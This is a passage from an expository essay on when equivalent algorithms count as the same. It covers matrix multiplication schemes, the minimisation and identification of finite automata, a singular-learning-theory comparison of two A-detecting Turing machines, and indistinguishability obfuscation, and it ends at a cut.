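Both methods multiply fixed combinations of A's entries by fixed combinations of B's entries, then build each output from a fixed combination of the products. Any method of this form is called a scheme. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026) lists the transformations that turn any correct scheme into another with the same number of multiplications. Two are trivial: reordering the products, and rescaling, such as doubling one factor of a product and halving the other. The remaining three use facts about matrices.

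- A change of basis relies on the identity (PAQ⁻¹)(QBR⁻¹) = P(AB)R⁻¹, where P, Q and R are any invertible matrices. One transforms A and B, applies the old scheme, and undoes P and R at the end. Q cancels by itself.
- Transposition swaps rows and columns. Since (AB)ᵀ = BᵀAᵀ, a scheme can multiply the transposed matrices in the opposite order and transpose the result.
- A cyclic shift exchanges the roles of the coefficients. Each product has one set of coefficients for A, one for B and one for the outputs. With the output coefficients written in transposed order, the conditions for a correct scheme treat the three sets alike, so each can take the next one's place.

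These changes can be called relabelling partly because they work on every correct scheme. Doubrovinski's program transformers had to meet a similar condition. A change of basis is also like redrawing a map with different axes.

The changes can still be quite visible. Let P and R do nothing, and let Q have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Strassen's scheme then becomes:

| Product | After the change of basis | Value |
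|---|---|---|
| m₁ | (a₁₁ − a₂₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₁ + b₂₂) | 2 · 20 = 40 |
| m₂ | a₂₂(b₁₁ + b₂₁) | 4 · 12 = 48 |
| m₃ | a₁₁b₁₂ | 1 · 6 = 6 |
| m₄ | (a₂₁ − a₂₂) b₁₁ | (−1) · 5 = −5 |
| m₅ | a₁₂b₂₂ | 2 · 8 = 16 |
| m₆ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂ + b₂₁ + b₂₂) | 2 · 26 = 52 |
| m₇ | (a₁₂ − a₁₁ + a₂₁ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | 0 · 15 = 0 |

The formulas for the outputs stay the same, and so do the results. But m₃ and m₅ are now two of the schoolbook products, and c₁₂ is the schoolbook sum. Anyone who compares intermediate results, as with the two XOR circuits, will find two different methods. An engineer may also care about the difference, because the new version needs only 16 additions and subtractions when repeated sums are computed once. So treating a change of basis as relabelling is a choice that suits someone interested only in the multiplications.

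### Why Strassen's scheme is unique

In 1978 Hans de Groote proved that these transformations can turn Strassen's scheme into any other scheme that multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications. Chiantini and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the orbit of Strassen's scheme, which is the set of all schemes the transformations can produce from it. This orbit contains every seven-multiplication scheme. It doesn't contain the schoolbook method, because the transformations don't change the number of multiplications.

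One can count the orbit by letting every entry and coefficient be 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. There are then six invertible 2×2 matrices, so there are 6³ = 216 ways to choose P, Q and R. Six of these choices only reorder Strassen's products, which leaves 216/6 = 36 different schemes. Cyclic shifts and transposition add no others, because they also only reorder his products. Of the 6 · 216 = 1,296 combined transformations, 36 leave Strassen's scheme unchanged apart from the order of its products. *On symmetries of the Strassen algorithm* (2014) also gives 36 symmetries for the algorithm in general, or 72 under a broader definition.

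We can count the different implementations of a function only after deciding which relabellings to ignore. In this small number system, there are 181,440 ways to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications if the order of the products matters, 36 if it doesn't, and one if methods that differ only by a change of basis also count as the same. With ordinary numbers, the first two counts are infinite and the third is still one.

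The answer also depends on which methods are candidates. De Groote's theorem covers schemes in which each product has entries of A on one side and entries of B on the other. If the entries are ordinary numbers, a method may also mix them, because xy = yx. Winograd used this in the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

where the last two products each depend on only one of the inputs, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. Spiizer (2026), in *Partial Homogenization and the Structure of Optimal Algebraic Algorithms*, classifies the seven-product methods for 2×2 matrices that may use such tricks. Besides Strassen's, they include a newly found algorithm, a group based on Winograd's trick, and a family with one adjustable parameter. Strassen's scheme is unique only among methods that never swap the order of a multiplication.

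### Tens of thousands of schemes for 3×3 matrices

The schoolbook method uses 27 multiplications to multiply two 3×3 matrices. In 1976 Julian Laderman published a scheme that uses 23. According to *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (Heule, Kauers and Seidl, 2019), Laderman wrote that he had found it by hand and would explain how in a later paper, which apparently never appeared.

Checking such a scheme is much easier than finding it. A scheme with 23 products has 621 coefficients, and it is correct for all inputs exactly when they satisfy 729 equations. Heule and his coauthors searched for solutions in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. They used a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The full problem was too hard, so in one approach they copied about half of the coefficients from a known scheme and let the solver find the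 rest. They then restored the plus and minus signs, which disappear modulo 2. The search took about 35 years of computing time and produced roughly 270,000 solutions that differed by more than the order of their products. Two schemes are equivalent if the transformations turn one into the other, and about 13,000 schemes remained after equivalent ones were counted as the same. The collection later grew to 17,376.

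A quick way to prove that two schemes are inequivalent is to compare the ranks of their coefficient matrices, where rank is the number of independent rows. Each product has three coefficient matrices, for A, for B and for the outputs. A change of basis preserves all three ranks, while transposition and cyclic shifts can only change their order. In Strassen's scheme, the ranks are (2, 2, 2) for m₁ and (1, 1, 1) for the other six products. Laderman's scheme has 13 products with ranks (1, 1, 1), four with (2, 2, 2), and two each with (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3). If no reordering of the three positions makes another scheme's list of ranks match Laderman's, the two schemes are inequivalent.

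Equal lists don't prove that two schemes are the same, however. The 17,376 schemes share only 387 rank patterns. For a full test, Heule and colleagues try to match the products of one scheme with those of the other, one pair at a time. Each proposed match gives linear equations for P, Q and R, and the program backtracks when no invertible solution remains. The program takes about a second per pair of schemes.

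By 2022 the collection had grown to more than 64,000 inequivalent schemes, and comparing every pair in a collection that large takes too long. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *A Normal Form for Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, solved this problem by using the first scheme in each orbit, under a fixed ordering, as the canonical form. Their method works in finite number systems such as arithmetic modulo 2. This canonical form discards only the relabelling, so inequivalent schemes keep different forms, whereas the canonical forms described earlier for Boolean functions discard the method.

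Perminov has since published 62,029 schemes, each with its own rank pattern. With the 17,376 earlier ones, and allowing for possible overlap, that makes at least 78,634 inequivalent schemes. Nobody knows the full number. Part of this count depends on the number system, because Heule and colleagues tested equivalence modulo 2. A change of basis that uses the fraction ½ has no counterpart modulo 2, so it could in principle connect two schemes that they counted separately.

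Free parameters complicate the count further. Heule and colleagues found families of schemes with up to 17 free parameters, and every choice of values gives a correct scheme. This alone doesn't prove that there are infinitely many inequivalent schemes, because changes of basis for 3×3 matrices also have 24 free parameters. P, Q and R have 27 entries between them, but multiplying any of the three by a constant doesn't change the resulting scheme, which removes three parameters.

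No one has found a scheme with 22 multiplications. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proves that none exists modulo 2. The proof reduces the possible left-hand factors of such a scheme to 75,327,600 sets and eliminates every one, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it. The result also rules out schemes with integer coefficients, because replacing each coefficient of a correct integer scheme with its remainder modulo 2 would give a correct scheme modulo 2. The argument does not cover schemes with coefficients such as ½. If all fractions are allowed, the minimum could be 21, 22 or 23.

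### From one small scheme to every size

Strassen's formulas never swap the order of a multiplication, so they remain true if the entries are themselves matrices. To multiply two 4×4 matrices, one can divide each into four 2×2 blocks and apply the formulas to the blocks. This takes seven block products of seven ordinary multiplications each, or 49 in total. For matrices of size n = 2ᵏ, repeating the step k times takes 7ᵏ = n^(log₂ 7) multiplications, or about n^2.81. The schoolbook method takes 8ᵏ = n³. Matrices of other sizes can be extended with rows and columns of zeros to the next power of two.

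| Size | Schoolbook multiplications | Strassen multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 64 | 49 |
| 32 | 32,768 | 16,807 |
| 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 | 282,475,249 |

Saving one of the eight multiplications at the smallest size therefore makes the number of multiplications grow more slowly with n. The extra additions don't change the exponent, but they mean that Strassen's method saves work only on larger matrices. If each addition, subtraction and multiplication counts as one operation, Strassen's method takes 7n^(log₂ 7) − 6n² operations and the schoolbook method takes 2n³ − n². The smallest power of two at which Strassen's method takes fewer operations is n = 1,024. The two methods would be harder to tell apart by timing than the adders, because doubling n multiplies the work by about seven for Strassen's method and about eight for the schoolbook method.

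A program can also combine the two methods. If it applies Strassen's step only three times and then uses the schoolbook method on the blocks, it does about a third fewer multiplications at large sizes, but its exponent is still 3. The exponent falls to 2.81 only if the number of Strassen steps grows with the matrix.

Some structural differences don't affect the growth rate. All the 23-multiplication schemes for 3×3 matrices have the same exponent, log₃ 23, or about 2.85, however different their products. This is worse than Strassen's exponent, which a 3×3 scheme could beat only with 21 or fewer multiplications. Uniqueness at one size also doesn't carry over to the next. Applying Strassen's scheme twice gives a 4×4 scheme with 49 products, but Spiizer notes that computer searches have found more than 14,000 inequivalent schemes with the same number of products.

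The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method for multiplying two n×n matrices can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Decades of work had lowered the known upper limit to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ω is at most 9/4, and in November a proof that it is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes both results. The November proof also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted.

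Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructs the fast algorithms, which OpenAI's first proof did not do. Pass finds a scheme for one fixed block size v that uses r products, with log_v r as close to 9/4 as desired, and applies it recursively to large matrices, as Strassen did with his scheme. But the constants are enormous, so the method has no practical use. Programs for large matrices use Strassen's algorithm, but *Strassen's 2x2 matrix multiplication algorithm* (2017) reports that programmers almost never implement anything more sophisticated.

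## Finding a letter in a string: finite automata and Turing machines

One function accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains at least one A, and rejects it otherwise. It accepts BA and rejects BB. The simplest machines that can compute it are deterministic finite automata, and the smallest of these is unique up to renaming its states, unlike the smallest circuits for addition and parity. Turing machines can compute the function in many ways. Two of these machines have become a test case for whether Bayesian inference could prefer one of two programs that give the same answers.

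### Merging states until two remain

A finite automaton reads a string once, from left to right, and has no tape to write on. Its only memory is its current state, one of finitely many. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next letter determine the next state. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends.

Designers often create two states that stand for the same condition, as Saranakomana (1975) notes in *Experiments with Finite State Machines*. This automaton has twice as many states as it needs:

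| State | Situation | After A | After B | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | nothing read yet | F | N | no |
| N | only Bs so far | F | N | no |
| F | A found, last letter was A | F | G | yes |
| G | A found, last letter was B | F | G | yes |

To find the states that can merge, we first separate the accepting states from the others, which gives the groups {S, N} and {F, G}. We then check whether each letter takes all the states in a group to the same group. If a letter takes them to different groups, we split the group and check again. Here an A takes both S and N to F, a B takes both to N, and every letter takes F and G to a state in {F, G}, so no group needs splitting. Merging each group leaves two states, "no A yet" and "A found".

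Any other deterministic automaton for this function can be reduced to the same two states, by a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. They called two strings equivalent if adding the same letters to the end of both always produces two accepted strings or two rejected ones. B and BBB are equivalent here, because both are rejected until an A is added. B and AB are not equivalent, because the function already rejects B and accepts AB. So there are two classes of strings, those with an A and those without.

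According to the theorem, a finite automaton can compute a function exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest deterministic automaton has one state for each class. If two strings lead to the same state, the automaton gives the same output for both after any continuation. Strings from different classes must therefore lead to different states, so the automaton needs at least as many states as there are classes. If it has exactly that many, each state stands for one class, and reading an A after a string x must lead to the state for the class of xA. The function determines every other move in the same way, so the smallest automata for a function differ only in the names of their states.

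Parity also has two classes, for strings with an even and an odd number of 1s, so its smallest automaton is unique. Yet the smallest circuits for the parity of ten bits can have any of more than 34 million tree shapes. An automaton must read the bits one at a time and in order, so the chain is the only shape possible. Its table also doesn't specify the hardware for a single step, so it doesn't distinguish the not-both design from the two-case design. The smallest automaton is therefore unique partly because its table describes the machine in less detail than a circuit does.

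### Identifying an automaton by experiment

The theorem assumes that we know the function on every string. In 1956, Edward F. Moore asked what someone could learn about a machine only by choosing its inputs and watching its outputs. He showed that such an experiment can identify the machine, up to renaming its states, if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states, the machine has no redundant states, and every state can be reached from every other.

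If an automaton has at most two states and returns to its start state before each test, five strings are enough to show that it looks for an A:

- It rejects the empty string, so the start state is a rejecting state.
- It accepts A, so an A leads from the start to a second state, which accepts.
- It rejects B, so a B leads from the start back to the start.
- It accepts AA and AB, so neither letter leads out of the second state.

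More states require more tests, but the number stays finite. Suppose that two automata have at most ten states each. The merging procedure can treat them as a single automaton with at most 20 states. It begins with two groups of states and can end with at most 20, and every round that changes anything adds at least one group, so it ends within 18 rounds. Each round corresponds to one more letter in the string that separates two states. If the automata differ, they therefore differ on some string of at most 18 letters, and there are 524,287 such strings to test.

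Without a limit on the number of states, no amount of testing can establish which function a machine computes. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes a box with two buttons and a light. After an hour of experiments, it seems that button 1 turns the light on and button 0 turns it off. A two-state machine would do this, but so would a larger machine that behaves differently only after four presses of button 1 in a row. Similarly, an automaton with 101 states can find As correctly in every string of up to 99 letters but wrongly accept a string of 100 Bs.

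The A-finding automaton also fails Moore's condition that every state be reachable from every other, because once it has read an A, no input can take it back to "no A yet". If it has already read an A and the experimenter cannot reset it, it behaves exactly like a machine that accepts everything.

Harrison (1967), in *A Remark on Determining the Number of States of a Sequential Machine*, recalls earlier proofs that external measurements cannot determine a machine's minimal form, and offers a solution that changes what counts as a measurement. Identifying the machine requires information beyond its answers, as with the adder, where checking four columns was enough because the same block repeated.

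### Where uniqueness and minimisation fail

A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states for the same letter, or none. It accepts a string if at least one possible sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. For the A-finding function, reading an A in the start state could lead either to the accepting state or back to the start state. On BAA, this automaton has two accepting runs, one for each A, whereas the deterministic automaton has a single run.

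No one-state automaton can compute this function, because its only state would have to both reject the empty string and accept A. Going through the possible tables shows that twelve different two-state automata with one start state can compute it. All twelve are therefore smallest, and no renaming of states turns one into another. The Myhill–Nerode argument no longer singles out one automaton, because a string can lead to several states at once, so single states need not correspond to classes of strings. Finding a smallest nondeterministic automaton is PSPACE-complete in general, which makes it at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

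No procedure can find a smallest equivalent machine for every Turing machine. The proof reuses the construction from the circuit families, which here turns any machine M into one that accepts a string of length n if M halts within n steps and rejects it otherwise. The new machine rejects every string exactly when M never halts. There are only finitely many smallest machines that reject every string, so a program could store a list of them. If a procedure could find a smallest equivalent of any machine, the program could solve the halting problem, which is impossible, by applying the procedure to the new machine and checking whether the result was on the list.

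The unlimited tape makes this possible. Rabin and Scott argued in an early paper on finite automata that Turing machines are too general to model real computers accurately, because even for simple calculations nobody can set a limit in advance on how much tape is needed.

### Two Turing machines that look for an A

Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, study two Turing machines, detectA(0) and detectA(1), that look for an A in a string. Each has the states "reject" and "accept" and starts in "reject" with the head on the first letter. The answer is the state after a fixed number of steps. Each cell in the table below gives the symbol to write, the next state and the movement of the head.

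| Symbol read | State | detectA(0) | detectA(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | reject | blank, reject, stay | B, reject, right |
| blank | accept | blank, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A | reject | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A | accept | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| B | reject | B, reject, right | blank, reject, right |
| B | accept | B, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |

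On the input BA, they run as follows:

| Steps taken | detectA(0) | detectA(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tape BA, head on B, reject | tape BA, head on B, reject |
| 1 | tape BA, head on A, reject | B erased, head on A, reject |
| 2 | tape BA, head on A, accept | tape blank, head on first square, accept |
| 3 | no change | tape blank, head one square further left, accept |

The first machine stops moving once it accepts. The second erases each letter it reads, and after accepting it keeps moving left forever. If the string has no A, detectA(0) stops at the first blank after the string, while detectA(1) continues to the right and writes a B on every blank square.

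The first machine is what a programmer might write. The second erases its input, though nobody designed it to. It came from an automated search that Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) describe in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*. The search randomly sampled possible programs, favouring those that fitted a set of example strings and answers.

Both machines work on strings of every length, given enough steps. Each has two states, the fewest possible for a machine that gives its yes-or-no answer as a state, so size doesn't help to choose between them. On every string of As and Bs, the two machines are in the same state after every step. Someone who recorded only their states would see the two-state automaton from the start of this section in both cases.

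Intervening on the state distinguishes the two machines. If we run both on BA for two steps and then force the state back to "reject", detectA(0) accepts again at the next step because its head is still on the A. The other machine can never accept again, since it has erased the A.

### Adding noise to a program

Murfet and Troiani wanted to describe a program's structure by how it responds to small disturbances. Ordinary programs don't allow small changes, since an entry in a machine's table can be "left" or "right" but nothing in between. So they consider a universal Turing machine, which runs other machines by reading their tables from a tape, and suppose it sometimes misreads an entry. A noisy code gives the probability of each misreading. Ordinary machines are the special cases where these probabilities are all zero.

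The tables above have six rows. In each row, the universal machine can misread the symbol to write in two ways, the next state in one way and the direction to move in two ways. That makes 30 possible errors, so 30 small numbers w₁, …, w₃₀, one for each error, describe any noisy code near detectA(0).

The universal machine takes a new reading of an entry each time it uses that entry, even to get a result it has already computed from it. For example, to find the right row for its second step, it compares the current state with the state in every row, taking a new reading for each comparison. A single misreading can therefore affect one comparison without affecting the others.

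The influence function gᵢ(x) measures how fast the probability of a wrong answer on input x rises as error i becomes more likely, starting from zero. It is also a whole number, because it counts the places in the computation where a single error of type i makes the answer wrong. For small amounts of noise, the probability of a wrong answer on x is approximately

g₁(x)w₁ + g₂(x)w₂ + … + g₃₀(x)w₃₀

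Murfet and Troiani square this probability and average it over the inputs to get a function H(w), which is zero for a machine that always answers correctly. Squaring the sum gives a term gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)wᵢwⱼ for every pair of errors. The Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how H curves, therefore has the entries

∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2 · average over x of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)

The Hessian entry for two errors is large if they tend to cause wrong outputs on the same inputs, and zero if they never do. Suppose a program sorts its inputs into two kinds and handles each kind with a separate section of code. An error in one section cannot affect the output for inputs handled by the other, so the Hessian has a block of zeros for pairs of errors from different sections. In this case, the curvature does reveal something about how the program is organised.

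### Four directions out of thirty

Murfet and Troiani calculated the whole Hessian for detectA(0), using two steps of running time and the six inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, all equally likely. Only six of the 30 errors can change the answer when they occur alone:

| Row (symbol, state) | Error | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | next state becomes accept | 1 on B |
| A, reject | next state becomes reject | 1 on BA |
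| A, accept | next state becomes reject | 1 on A, AB and AA |
| B, reject | next state becomes accept | 1 on B and BA, 2 on BB |
| B, reject | head stays | 2 on BA |
| B, reject | head moves left | 1 on BA |

Errors in what the machine writes never matter, because it doesn't return to a square after leaving it, and once it has accepted, the symbol under its head no longer affects the answer. A misreading in the row for "A, accept" matters on every string that starts with A, because the machine uses that row for its second step.

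Three of the six errors affect only BA, with influences of 1, 2 and 1. To this order of accuracy, these three differ only in strength, so they count as one direction. H therefore curves in four independent directions and is flat to second order in the other 26.

In the two flat directions that come from combining these errors, one error cancels the effect of another, which would require a negative probability. Murfet and Troiani point out that these directions lead out of the space of noisy codes. All the influence functions are zero or positive, so within that space any mixture of the six errors makes wrong answers more likely.

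Some of the other 24 errors can cause a wrong answer when two occur together. For instance, if detectA(0) writes an A in place of a B and also fails to move, it can find an A that wasn't in the input. These effects belong to higher-order terms, which the Hessian leaves out.

### How inference could prefer one equivalent program

Bayesian inference gives each candidate explanation a prior weight before any data arrive, then increases the weight of explanations that predict the data well. If the candidates were only exact programs, no number of examples could change the relative weights of detectA(0) and detectA(1), because they make the same predictions.

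In the space of noisy codes, one instead compares the total weight of the codes near each machine. A machine that tolerates many kinds of error has more nearby codes that still give almost correct outputs, so those codes keep more weight in total. The learning coefficient λ measures this tolerance. The volume of nearby codes with loss at most ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε decreases, so a smaller λ means a more tolerant machine. In an ordinary statistical model where every parameter has its own effect, λ is half the number of parameters.

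Sumio Watanabe's theory of such models gives an approximate formula for the weight of a neighbourhood after n examples. The negative logarithm of the weight, before dividing by a constant that is the same for all neighbourhoods, is

n · (average loss on the examples) + λ log n + smaller terms

Two machines that always give the right answers have the same average loss, so when the number of examples n is large, their relative posterior weight depends mainly on their learning coefficients, λ₁ and λ₂. The weight of the first relative to the second grows roughly as n^(λ₂ − λ₁). With 1,000 examples and a difference of one half, this factor is about 32, ignoring smaller terms. With few examples, a machine that makes some mistakes can have more posterior weight than a correct one if its λ is small enough.

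Murfet and Troiani use the term structural Bayesianism for the view that inference can favour programs for their internal structure as well as for their predictions. Both machines fit the examples equally well, so any preference between them comes from the assumptions about which codes are possible, how likely each code is beforehand and what kinds of error can occur.

This preference is related to the more familiar preference for short programs. Clift and colleagues proved that the λ of a task is at most ½(M + N)c, where M and N are the numbers of states and symbols available, and c is the smallest product of states and symbols that any correct machine uses. A machine that uses few rows leaves the others free to vary, which adds flat directions. But λ also depends on how a machine uses each row, so two programs of equal length could have different values of λ.

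In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) connect λ to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ) and adds up the weights of all programs that produce the data. They prove that, for a broad class of statistical models, the resulting code length for n data points is at most n times the loss plus λ log n, apart from smaller terms. This bound applies to a whole model and doesn't compare programs that compute the same function.

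### Whether the two machines actually differ

Murfet and Troiani state that two algorithms for the same function can have different geometries, but their direct comparison of detectA(0) and detectA(1) covers only one kind of error. In this error, the universal machine misreads the next state as "reject" when the machine it is simulating finds its first A. This can make the answer wrong only on BA in both machines, so both have an average squared influence of 1/6 and a second derivative of 1/3. Murfet and Troiani conclude that the machines have the same geometry in this direction.

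They do not work out the other 29 directions for detectA(1), but applying their counting method to its table again gives six errors that can each change the answer alone, and four independent directions. One error is in a different row because detectA(1) moves left onto a blank after finding an A at the start of a string. Its sensitive row is therefore "blank, accept" instead of "A, accept". This difference in how the machines work does not change the amount of curvature.

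Only one influence changes in size, the one for the head staying put on BA when it should move right. It is 2 for detectA(0) and 1 for detectA(1). The error makes one comparison use the wrong symbol, which is a B in detectA(0) and a blank in detectA(1), because detectA(1) has erased the B. With either machine, the universal machine can miss the row for A and so fail to accept. With detectA(0), it can also find the row for A and then wrongly match the row for B further down, whose "reject" replaces the "accept". With detectA(1), the false match is with the row for blanks, which comes before the row for A, so the correct match replaces the false one. If the table listed the rows for A first, both influences would be 2.

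So the second-order calculation gives little reason to expect Bayesian inference to prefer either machine. It doesn't rule out a preference, because λ also depends on higher-order terms. Waring (2021), in *Geometric Perspectives on Program Synthesis and Semantics*, develops algebraic methods for computing such coefficients, but Murfet and Troiani give no value of λ for either machine.

Clift and colleagues estimated λ for the A-finding task as a whole, not for each machine. Their estimates range from about 3.2 to 8.1, depending on the maximum length of the strings and a setting of the sampler. All are far below 15, which is half the number of directions. They also found a 14-dimensional family of noisy codes that all answer correctly, which proves that λ is at most (30 − 14)/2 = 8. These results show that the task leaves a lot of freedom in the code, but they can't show that one correct machine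 has a smaller λ than another.

Error correction is a more promising source of a difference. A machine that repeats a calculation and takes a majority vote can still give the right answer after any single error in the repeated part, so many low-order terms of H vanish and the upper limits on λ fall. But the voting needs extra code, which the universal machine can also misread. Murfet and Troiani leave open whether error correction can help a Turing machine more than the extra code hurts it.

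### Encoding, running time and inputs

The geometry depends on both the machine and the universal machine that runs it. Murfet and Troiani give the example of a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running that part. Errors in that part would then have no effect, and the geometry would not reflect its structure. Changing the universal machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, which is a standard theorem. No such theorem is known for these geometries, and Murfet and Troiani doubt that a program has one natural geometry.

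They also fix the running time. With a limit of two steps, neither machine can accept BBA, because each would read the A only in its third step. Two steps are also too few for the intervention described above, in which detectA(0) needs a third step to recover. Giving both machines enough time to finish on every input would not remove the problem, because a machine that normally finishes can run forever after an error. The geometry may therefore keep changing as the time limit rises.

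The set of inputs is also finite. Murfet and Troiani justify this by noting that a machine can read only a limited stretch of tape in a fixed number of steps, so only finitely many input patterns can affect the result. They could choose a much larger time limit and set of strings, but any choice would still cover only finitely many cases. Both machines find an A in strings of every length, but the calculation of four directions out of 30 covers only six strings of at most two letters.

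## Obfuscated circuits: when even the code does not show the method

In the earlier cases, anyone with a full description of a circuit or machine could see how it worked. A Kogge–Stone adder has gates that a ripple-carry adder lacks, and the table for detectA(1) includes the instructions that erase letters. Cryptographers have asked whether a program, called an obfuscator, could rewrite a circuit so that even its full description no longer reveals the original design. Under assumptions that researchers have studied for years, an obfuscator can hide which of two equivalent circuits it started from.

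### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The definition comes from a 2001 paper, whose full version is Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*. An indistinguishability obfuscator O takes a circuit C, usually makes some random choices, and outputs a new circuit O(C), under three conditions:

- O(C) computes the same function as C.
- O(C) is at most polynomially larger than C.
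- If C₁ and C₂ have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can tell O(C₁) from O(C₂).

A test T is any polynomial-time program that reads the obfuscated circuit and outputs 0 or 1. The third condition requires the difference

|Pr[T(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[T(O(C₂)) = 1]|

to be negligible, which means that it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse polynomial as the circuit size k grows. In later versions of the definition, k is a separate security parameter, which a user can raise without changing the circuit.

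The 32-bit ripple-carry adder has 157 gates and the Kogge–Stone adder has 451, so we first pad the smaller one with 294 useless gates. After obfuscation, every feature that an observer can compute efficiently has almost the same distribution for both adders, including the depth, the value of each gate on chosen inputs, and the output after someone forces a gate to 1. If the depths differed noticeably, for example, an observer could use depth to tell the adders apart. Timing and interventions distinguished the original adders, but they can't distinguish the obfuscated ones, even if the observer has complete plans of both designs.

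### Canonical forms as erasers of structure

Barak and colleagues give a very simple obfuscator that replaces a circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Equivalent circuits of equal size then become the same circuit, so even an observer with unlimited time cannot tell which one was the original.

The not-both circuit for XOR has four gates and the two-case circuit has five, so we add an unused gate to the first to make them the same size. Suppose the obfuscator goes through all circuits of up to five gates, starting with the smallest, and stops at the first that computes XOR. It then turns both circuits into the four-gate not-both circuit, because no other XOR circuit is as small. An observer will find a gate for "a OR b" and another for "a AND b", and interventions will confirm what these gates do. But the gates are there because of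 the search order, and a different order could have turned both circuits into the two-case circuit, so the new circuit's method, though clear, is not evidence of the method in the original.

For deterministic finite automata, merging states and then numbering them in a fixed order does the same job quickly. Goldwasser and Rothblum prove in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* that ordered decision diagrams, a related class of programs that read their input once from left to right, can also be obfuscated.

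For general circuits, the search for the first equivalent circuit takes exponential time with any known method. If P equalled NP, it would be fast:

1. Whether two circuits disagree on some input is an NP question, so a program could test equivalence quickly.
2. Whether some equivalent circuit of the given size has a description that starts with 0 would then also be an NP question, because a program could quickly check any proposed circuit.
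3. The obfuscator could settle the first bit of the description this way, then the second, and so on. A description of 1,000 bits would take about 1,000 questions.

Conversely, a fast method for finding canonical forms would prove P = NP, because comparing the canonical forms of two circuits would be a fast way to test whether they are equivalent.

An efficient obfuscator that makes random choices probably cannot erase all trace of the original either. If it produced exactly the same distribution of outputs for any two equivalent circuits of equal size, C₁ and C₂, then some random choices for C₁ and some for C₂ would lead to the same output circuit. Those choices would be a short proof that C₁ and C₂ are equivalent, because anyone could rerun the obfuscator with them, and circuits for different functions can never lead to the same output. Every true equivalence would then have a short proof,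 so NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. Goldwasser and Rothblum prove that even an efficient obfuscator whose output distributions are only very close would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes built on NP, to its second level.

So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, an efficient obfuscator leaves some trace of the original circuit in at least some cases. No efficient test can detect this trace, though an observer with unlimited time could.

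### What no obfuscator can hide

Barak and colleagues first considered a more ambitious goal, the virtual black box. It requires that anything an observer can efficiently work out from the obfuscated program, someone who can only run it on chosen inputs could also work out efficiently. In *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, Barak calls this arguably the most natural notion of security for obfuscators. The 2001 paper proved that no obfuscator can achieve it for all programs.

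The proof starts with two programs that share secret strings α and β, each k bits long:

- C(x) outputs β if x = α, and a string of zeros otherwise.
- D(P) takes the code of a program P, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

Someone who can only query the programs has to guess α to learn anything useful. If k is 128, a guess succeeds with probability 1/2¹²⁸, so C looks just like a program Z that always outputs zeros. Someone who has the code can feed C into D and get 1, whereas feeding Z into D gives 0 unless β is all zeros. Obfuscation cannot prevent this, because the obfuscated C computes the same function and D only needs to run it. The rest of the proof combines the two programs into one and handles the fixed input length of circuits.

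Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), Barak and colleagues also construct a family of circuits whose members can each be reconstructed exactly, by a fast procedure, from any circuit that computes the same function. Querying the function without seeing such a circuit reveals almost nothing about the original.

The procedure returns the same circuit for every implementation of the function, so its output cannot show which method a particular implementation uses. This makes it a fast canonical form for this family. It does recover a secret from the code that queries cannot efficiently find, but the function determines that secret, so it is the same for every implementation.

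Virtual black-box obfuscation aims to hide facts about the function, while indistinguishability obfuscation aims to hide which implementation one started from. Goldwasser and Rothblum connected the two kinds of secrecy with best-possible obfuscation, which requires that the obfuscated program reveal no more than any other program of similar size for the same function. They proved that for efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to indistinguishability obfuscation. To see why indistinguishability obfuscation implies best-possible obfuscation, suppose that an observer learns something from O(C₁), and that C₂ is an equivalent circuit of the same size. Anyone who has C₂ can obfuscate it and apply the observer's procedure to O(C₂). The result must look the same, because otherwise the procedure would distinguish O(C₁) from O(C₂). So C₂ also reveals anything that O(C₁) reveals.

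The guarantee is only relative, so if every small circuit for a function reveals some fact, the obfuscated circuit may reveal it too.

### A construction and its assumptions

For years, every proposed indistinguishability obfuscator depended on new assumptions made specifically to prove it secure, and researchers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction for all polynomial-size circuits that needs only four assumptions, each with a longer history:

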